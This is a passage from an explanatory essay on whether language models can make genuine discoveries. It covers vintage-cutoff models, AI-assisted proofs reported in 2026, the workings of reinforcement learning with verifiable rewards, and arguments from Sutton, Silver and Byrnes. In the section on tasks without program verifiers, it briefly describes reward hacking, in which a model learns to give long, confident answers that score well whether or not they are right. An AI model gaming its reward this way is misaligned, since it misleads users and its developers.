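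The choice of training text also matters. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from a single collection of Harvard's library books, and only 0.13% from Royal Society scientific papers. The text is in English, as is nearly all of Talkie's, so neither model was trained on the range of scientific literature available to Einstein, who, like Planck and Riemann, published mainly in German.

Talkie's small size makes its failures hard to interpret, and its successes are also in doubt because later text leaked into its training data. When someone asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some of the "old" documents evidently had the wrong date, or a modern introduction or footnote. If Talkie had produced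 the equivalence principle, nobody could have been sure that the idea wasn't in its training data. General relativity is an especially bad test because it was famous well before 1930.

The cutoffs mostly work. Levine and colleagues tested how well Talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and its errors rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in vintage models using a separate list of 2,344 events, while a modern model's errors stayed fairly flat. But an average over thousands of events can't rule out that a single footnote about curved space got into the training data.

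Modern knowledge can also get in during post-training. Talkie learned to hold a conversation partly from ratings by one version of Anthropic's model Claude and from practice chats with another. An earlier version of Talkie picked up the habit of writing listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the old passages, although Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

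The 1911 cutoff in Hassabis's test is also a problem, because Einstein had his "happiest thought" in 1907 and published the equivalence principle well before 1911. A model with a complete library up to 1911 could read about the jump instead of making it. That would leave mainly the mathematical work, which Zahavy thinks an LLM could do. A cutoff of 1906 would test the jump better. Machina Mirabilis had an early enough cutoff, but Hla put the elevator thought experiment in the prompt.

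### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers can use the strongest models available, and the training data can't contain an answer that nobody has found.

In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan, who ran the orbit experiment in which the model did badly, called the result a genuine conceptual advance, according to 张. The AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply trying every possibility. Mullainathan added that it still drew together ideas from the existing literature. The result was mostly a new combination of those ideas.

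On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That means it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

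Every correct proof in the collection is a new deduction. Many probably needed only known techniques, which the model combined in new ways or pursued further than anyone had bothered to.

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released the same day, went further. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many small constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the conjecture is true, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods on many practical optimisation problems.

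Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She had spent years on the conjecture, so she was well placed to judge whether the idea was already in the literature. Among these results, the proof is the clearest example of a new concept. But it uses existing definitions and settles a question that people had posed, so it didn't give mathematics a new subject the way Einstein gave physics a new theory of gravity.

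On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by an internal model that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space leaves one line, its axis, in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must also map some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the model built an operation for which no such part exists. This counterexample falls between a deduction and a new concept. The definitions were old and the proof is short, so the hard part was thinking of an object that nobody had managed to describe.

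In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians could state it in nineteenth-century terms, so the proof is at the very least a long deduction from known axioms. The fame of the problem doesn't show whether the proof also needed new concepts.

These results refute the broadest claims about what language models can't do. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that such models can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't reach valid results beyond them. Their evidence is that an LLM failed to produce realistic measurements for an unusual electrical circuit. The invented data fit the model's own formula to within 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real readings deviated by thousandths of an ohm because instruments are noisy. A physicist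 who had never measured the circuit couldn't have supplied the readings either, so the experiment is a poor test of discovery.

Zahavy's position holds up better because it was always mainly about physics. Zahavy says mathematicians also need the jump, but might make it by exploring formal systems instead of imagining sensations. The Unique Games proof suggests that models can now do this. Physics may still be different. A mathematician can explore a formal system on paper, but a physicist has to guess which of many consistent theories describes the real world, and sometimes wait years for the measurement that decides it.

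It is also unclear how much each pathway contributed, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much of their models' mathematical ability came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. The Unique Games construction would strongly support the data-led view if a model produced it mainly by recombining what it had read, but it could count mostly in favour of the lab-led view if the model learned to invent constructions through millions of attempts at other problems. Training a vintage model on old text and then letting it practise on proofs would help to distinguish these explanations.

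### Choosing what to work on

In all of these mathematical results, people had already decided which questions mattered. Planck's work shows why that decision can be important. His formula for the radiation from hot objects matched experiments fairly well. According to 张, he could have blamed the remaining imperfections on error, but kept asking about them and arrived at the idea that energy comes in packets.

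Epoch AI's November 2026 test of AI models on its own work comes closer to this sort of research, although Epoch still set the tasks. People graded the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

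Hong reports that on the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The test was small, and ordinary employees rarely invent new concepts either. But this weakness is different from the one Zahavy describes. Models that can prove famous conjectures can evidently have new ideas, yet here they mostly settled for old ones. One likely reason is that a model can see that a proof has failed and try something else, while a mediocre research report looks finished. The models also judged their own work poorly, preferring it to better work by people.

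## What laboratories add through practice and reward

The leading companies haven't shown how much of their models' ability comes from practice after pretraining, but researchers can measure this in smaller open models by testing them before and after that practice. Most of this research is on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### One round of practice

The developer needs a question and a program that can check answers to it, which researchers call a verifier. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes the procedure, each round has four steps:

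1. The model receives the question, such as a competition problem in algebra.
2. It writes several separate attempts. These differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures become less likely.

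In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same question. Researchers call this comparison the advantage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. (A tiny number added to s prevents division by zero.) In its simplest form, the update is then

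change in weights = η × average of (Aᵢ × ∇ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to attempt i, ∇ log pᵢ is the direction that makes the attempt more likely, and η is the step size. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift any token's probability.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the wrong attempts to the correct ones.

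Suppose the attempts differ in only one choice. The model can use algebra, which gives the right answer, or trial and error, which gives a wrong one, and it starts with a 25% chance of choosing algebra. Each of the two successes pushes the score for algebra up by 1.73 × 0.75. Each of the six failures also pushes it up, by 0.58 × 0.25, because making trial and error less likely leaves more probability for algebra. The average push is 0.43 up for algebra and 0.43 down for trial and error. With the half-size step from the freezer example, the chance of choosing algebra rises from 25% to 34%.

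A real attempt contains thousands of such choices. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, an attempt could run to 14,336 tokens, and every token in it got the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the wasted steps in a correct attempt along with the good ones, and separating them takes many repetitions. Pretraining gives much more detailed feedback because it corrects the model's prediction at every token.

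### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the question doesn't change the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from the hardest problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts are right, though the model then has less to learn.

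When success is rare, most of the practice is wasted. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. A network with random weights would do far worse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Pretraining makes success common enough to reinforce, because a model trained on a lot of mathematics mostly makes sensible attempts.

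In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure how much pretraining affects the results of reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on the moves of human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only if every move was right. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of practice, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A language model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

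For a model of 20 million weights, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. Reading more games helped the model more at first, but practice helped more once it could solve some of the puzzles.

### Whether practice creates ability or brings it out

A model might learn many abilities in pretraining that it seldom uses. If so, reinforcement learning could raise test scores just by making the model use them more often. To test this, researchers take the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, and give it many attempts at each problem. They report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

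Practice can raise a model's average score on a single attempt yet reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and practice raises its success rate to 80% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

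*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with and without reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

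Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one attempt with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model already gave high probability to the kind of solution the trained model wrote. They conclude that current methods bring out existing ability rather than create new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved problems that its base model couldn't.

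*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion weights. After brief practice, the model solved 29 problems that it had got wrong, but the original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The study also reports that longer practice can modestly improve reasoning.

These experiments show that the base model could already produce the solutions, but how often it produces them also matters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. A student gets no credit in an exam for an answer they would have given on the 200th try. If practice turns a solution that appears in one of 200 attempts into one that appears in half of them, then for most purposes the model has gained an ability.

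The best evidence that practice can go further comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training text. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

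Ordinary practice failed too, because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, in proportion to the number of tests each program passed, until the model occasionally wrote a fully correct program. At that point they switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

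The new skill didn't carry over to every kind of problem. In separate experiments, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models coped with harder versions and with combinations of skills they had practised separately, such as a rotating object inside a rotating box, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found an explanation for the conflicting results. To control all the pretraining data, they trained small models only on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then had the models practise on problems of different lengths.

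- Practice never improved pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, which the models had already mastered, though it did improve their first attempts.
- Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones of up to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points.
- Practice on problems of 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, didn't reliably help.

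The update formula roughly predicts this, since a group of attempts is informative only if some succeed and some fail. Yue and colleagues mostly tested kinds of problems pretraining had covered well, while Sun and colleagues chose a kind it had not covered well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether practice could help a model apply a skill in a new setting, such as moving from problems about zoos to problems about schools. Practice failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it worked well, even on problems much longer than those the model had read in that setting. The model evidently needs some familiarity with a subject, but human text doesn't have to cover it thoroughly.

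Later research fits this account but shows how hard it is to tell whether an ability is new. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a difficult mathematics exam, that share fell. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 instead of 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. Those strategies may not be new, because one that the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by using rare strategies more often.

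Practice can work better when a model also learns from a stronger model's examples. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve and trained it on a teacher model's solutions. They then returned to ordinary practice. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas practice alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Imitation explains part of this gain, since the new methods came from the teacher's solutions.

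Practice seems to create new ability when a model can already make some progress, and mainly to improve reliability when it is already competent. A developer can repeat the process with harder problems as the model improves, so the limit Yue and colleagues found for one course of practice need not be permanent. It is unclear how far this could go, because all these experiments used models of at most 32 billion weights, far weaker than the models that produced the proofs of 2026. The lab-led view is right that practice can take a model beyond its base, but the first successes have so far depended on human text.

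### How the gains grow with computation

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this kind of practice. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one AI chip, and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of practice, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

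In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after one million.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one practice run, for a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that some methods look best in small runs but level off at lower performance, so a laboratory that compared methods using only small runs could pick the wrong one.

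The ceiling depends on the method, the model and the set of problems, so it is not a fixed limit on what practice can achieve. In an early version of the researchers' method, it rose from 52% to 61% when they did the calculations in the network's last layer with more precise numbers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, a much larger model in the same research matched the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the practice computation. This again suggests that better pretraining makes practice more productive.

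Simpler curves can also fit. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. When they nearly doubled the computation, a model that practised only mathematics stayed close to the line, but one that also practised programming levelled off. The predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that an agent's Elo rating, a score from competitive chess, rose by a steady amount each time computation grew by the same factor. The pattern held for extrapolations of up to a hundredfold.

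Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Developers quickly used this room for growth. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Increases of that size can't continue for long once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, because from then on they multiply the total computation needed to train a model.

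### Tasks that no program can mark

A verifier can check a sum or run a program's tests, but it can't tell whether an essay is good. For work like essays, developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a reward model only approximates what people want, so the model being trained can learn to exploit its flaws. It might learn to give long, confident answers because they score well whether or not they are right, which is one form of reward hacking.

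This would hardly matter if practice on checkable tasks improved everything else. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The table gives scores in per cent. The last column is from AlpacaEval, in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

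| Practice | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, marked by a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics problems, marked by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests, marked by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice on checkable questions helped with open-ended requests, but only about half as much as direct practice. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3. The exact scores depend on the judge's preferences, which may resemble the reward model's, but the gap remained on a second test that discounted long answers and heavy formatting.

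In the mathematics column, practice on chat requests raised scores almost as much as practice on mathematics did. The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from chatting, so most of the gain looks like better use of what it had already learned rather than new ability. Mathematics practice kept a small advantage on the hardest exam problems (14.3% against 11.7%), where one would expect it to add new ability.

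Transfer also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics practice to a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that practice in one subject will help in another.

For now, laboratories have to find a reward for each kind of work they care about. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a reward for expert writing, because models that practise without a good reward tend to produce fluent but poor text. The need for such rewards may help explain why models lag at work like Surge AI's tax tasks.

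### Human data as a ceiling

Some researchers think that practice should replace human data instead of adding to it. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it end up ahead. Researchers tend to assume instead that the available computation will stay the same, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, so researchers should build in only methods for discovering them.

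People who scale up LLMs often cite this essay, since a transformer learns from raw text without hand-written rules of grammar. Sutton has come to see LLMs differently. *The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on one of his talks, records his objection that LLMs learn essentially by imitation, so the quality of human data limits what they can achieve. He also objects that they stop learning once their developers freeze the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that the field is strange for needing a special term for it.

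In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities "predominantly from experience". They accept that training on human data has made LLMs remarkably general, but they argue that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Events since then have partly supported them. Progress accelerated after reasoning models arrived, and these models practise with rewards, but every one of them was first trained on human text.

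A program that only imitates experts will have trouble beating the best of them, but this ceiling need not hold for a program that starts by imitating and then practises. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, learned from human games before it played against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. The models that proved open conjectures in 2026 also began with human data and went beyond it.

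According to a NUS News report on one of Sutton's lectures, later programs that learn from experience include AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is weak support for doing without human data, because it combined AlphaZero's learning method with a pretrained language model.

### What AlphaZero had that most work lacks

AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi without any human games, is the best evidence that human data can be unnecessary. Its network takes a board position, gives a probability for each legal move and predicts who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices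 and its predictions closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

This depends on having the exact rules of the game. The search can look many moves ahead because the rules determine what position each move will produce. A manager considering a price increase has no such rules for predicting how customers or competitors will respond.

AlphaZero could also play an enormous number of games, since a simulated game needs very few resources and losing one does no harm. A clinical trial takes years, and nobody can repeatedly bankrupt a company to find out what works. Every game of chess also ends in an undisputed win, loss or draw, whereas it may take ten years to learn whether a research programme was a good idea, and even then people may disagree.

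Under the update formula, self-play also gives even a network with random weights something to learn from, because any game against a copy of itself produces a winner unless it is drawn. The opponent improves along with the network, so the difficulty stays about right. A hard mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't get easier for a weak model, so the model may earn no reward early on. Shen and colleagues cite this lack of early rewards, and the huge number of things a language model could write, as reasons why learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models.

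Mathematics and programming share many of a board game's advantages. A proof checker applies exact rules, a failed program does little harm, and in both fields it is clear whether an attempt succeeded. Someone still has to supply suitable problems, which is why projects such as *ReSyn* generate questions and verifiers automatically. Models have also improved most in mathematics and programming. The analogy with AlphaZero therefore holds quite well for some intellectual work, but is much weaker for work that involves other people or slow experiments.

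AlphaZero also wasn't general in the sense that matters for AGI. The same algorithm learned three games, but a separate network had to learn each one from scratch. According to Transformer, tricks learned in chess wouldn't automatically help with protein folding, although the way of learning might. LLMs do have this breadth, since one network covers law, cookery and physics.

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is making the largest attempt to get past these limits. *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (Forbes, 2026) reports that Silver told investors he would build digital environments in which AI systems learn without human data or intervention. One investor said the pitch had no slides or written plan and raised more questions than it answered.

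Ineffable has still raised $1.1 billion, at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without a product or revenue. Forbes found that investors including the venture firm Sequoia had put in the first $11 million about a month earlier, at less than a seventieth of the later share price, so the valuation is a poor guide to what the earliest backers thought the idea was worth. In June, Ineffable agreed to use Google's data centres and Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company has since hired several DeepMind veterans and still plans to use the methods that worked for games.

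Silver hasn't shown how those methods would produce a system that can do human work. Someone has to decide what the digital environments contain and what earns a reward in them, and those decisions reintroduce human knowledge. The system would also have to deal with people at some point, and an artificial world wouldn't teach it English or the tax code. People invented both, so it could learn them only from people or from what people have written. An agent from such a world might learn them very quickly if its experience had made it a good enough learner, but it would still be learning from human culture, only later and perhaps from much less of it.

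## The case for a different learning algorithm

Silver wants to change what an AI system learns from. Steven Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm itself has to change, and his argument starts from the human brain:

- The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs much the same learning algorithm throughout.
- People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets.
- A compact and very general learning algorithm therefore exists, though nobody knows how it works.
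- LLMs don't have it, and more training won't give it to them.

Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a future AI that uses such an algorithm. Despite the mathematical proofs of 2026, he still describes the brain's algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" in *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026). In the 2025 version, he predicted that someone would eventually reverse-engineer the algorithm or reinvent something similar.

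### Whether the cortex is one learning algorithm

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, models the world and makes plans. It produces little of use at birth and learns continuously from then on. The steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies inborn drives such as hunger.

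The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks these units start out more or less random and learn nearly everything they come to do. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he bases this partly on studies of newborns and partly on how similar the regions of the cortex are.

Experiments on ferrets give some of the most striking support. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use these cells to see.

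The main objection is that people are born with a great deal of mental structure. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the learning view with evolved modularity, an older theory in which the mind consists largely of specialised parts that evolution shaped for particular jobs. Within minutes of birth, babies prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general.

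In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) objects to the emphasis on a repeating unit. He proposes that rodents, primates, humans, and whales and dolphins have four brain architectures, which differ in how feedback signals travel. Human neurons have unusually few ion channels, the pores that carry their electrical signals, and he argues that this frees energy for long-distance connections. If he is right, a researcher who understood one small patch of cortex would still miss much of what makes human brains special. But this is a theory, and nobody has shown that these differences explain human intelligence.

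In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also argues that even if the cortex isn't uniform, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes. Chinchilla's weights take up 180 times as much space. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to list, so the genome can only hold instructions for growing a brain that learns.

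The small size of the genome answers the objection about inborn structure fairly well, because it limits how much structure can be inborn. But the recipe for an LLM is short too. A few thousand lines of code can define and train a transformer, and the gigabytes of weights come from the data. So the size of the genome shows that a compact recipe can produce general intelligence, but not that the brain's recipe is better than the one developers already have.

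### One design for every job

Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is better because of how people take up new work. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them who wants to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot can try it and improve within hours, without a research project or a change to that design. Most AI researchers expect that a person or another AI will have to adapt AI to each new field, but Byrnes expects that an AGI could learn the work without this help.

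Culture is a large part of how people do this, and no individual invented farming or rockets from scratch. But Byrnes argues that billions of people over thousands of years produced all of it without an outside supply of training data. He imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a virtual world for a century, and expects that they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think a sealed group of LLMs would produce anything comparable.

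Another reply is that babies only seem to learn quickly because evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. The genome's small size counts against this, because evolution could pass on at most a few hundred megabytes of what it had "learned". Evolution is more relevant as a warning that even a short learning algorithm can be very hard to find, since it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to human ones. Byrnes estimates that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms choose among about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) options. That is a tiny fraction of the programs someone could write, so researchers will probably need to understand what they are looking for.

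### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that if a far better algorithm existed, somebody would probably have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he gives a few examples of valuable ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also points out that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

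His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2025 had been open for 166 years despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes argued that a proof might still exist, and might even be simple but hard to find.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he found it while working with Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved it to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a vital suggestion near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that it is correct in *Lean verification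 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

The proof supports Byrnes's point by showing that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a very long time. It also weakens his wider case, because LLMs, which he considers a dead end, helped find it. If the missing learning algorithm resembles the Riemann hypothesis, LLMs might help find that too.

A computer can check every step of a proof, but the only sure test of a theory of the cortex is to build it and see whether it learns. Byrnes notes that neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, that the theories contradict each other, and that simulations based on them are still toy models. Decades of work and billions of dollars haven't settled the matter. He takes this as evidence that the algorithm is hard to find, but a sceptic could equally conclude that there is no simple algorithm.

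### Learning that lasts

None of this shows that LLMs lack what the brain has. *Foom & Doom 1* simply states that they lack it. Byrnes gave his main reason in March 2026, in an argument about continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after the main training ends.

Byrnes thinks people often confuse this with keeping track of information. A longer prompt or better notes let a model look up more facts, but he means how a person changes over 20 years in a career. No set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, just as GPT-2 would not become GPT-5 with any prompt.

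Many people hope that a model could learn how to learn by imitating learners. Byrnes examines this idea using DeepMind's deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games on its own. The network estimates how many points each possible move will lead to, and after each move an update rule adjusts its weights to make the estimates more accurate. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move the network makes over a million steps of *Breakout*, as its play improves from random to skilled. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing.

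The real deep Q network would keep changing its weights and improving. To keep up, the transformer would have to simulate all of that network's weights, and every update to them, within its own temporary activity. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that transformers can imitate a few steps of this kind of learning within a prompt. Byrnes doubts that they can imitate millions of steps, because each depends on the last. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will do after millions of updates is to run it, and that a developer who does so is no longer relying on imitation.

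Some researchers think they have seen models learn how to learn by imitation. They train a transformer on the full history of another program's improvement and find that it improves at new tasks without any change to its weights. As a strict test, Byrnes proposes checking whether the transformer ever does better than anything it saw the other program do. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game can then beat it in five minutes, but that only shows they learned the friend's solution.

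A reader who disagreed with Byrnes pointed to a chart in which a student program did much better than its teacher, but later conceded that the chart covered only the start of the teacher's training and that the student had probably studied much better play from later in that training. Another reader reported a small success in training an LSTM to imitate a simple method for choosing between slot machines. The LSTM was trained on runs of 50 plays and kept learning correctly up to the 100th play. The method it imitated only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than learning a profession.

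### The linear-algebra thought experiment

Byrnes applies the same idea to science by imagining an LLM trained on text with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices, removed. The model then gets several linear-algebra textbooks in its prompt and has to answer hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

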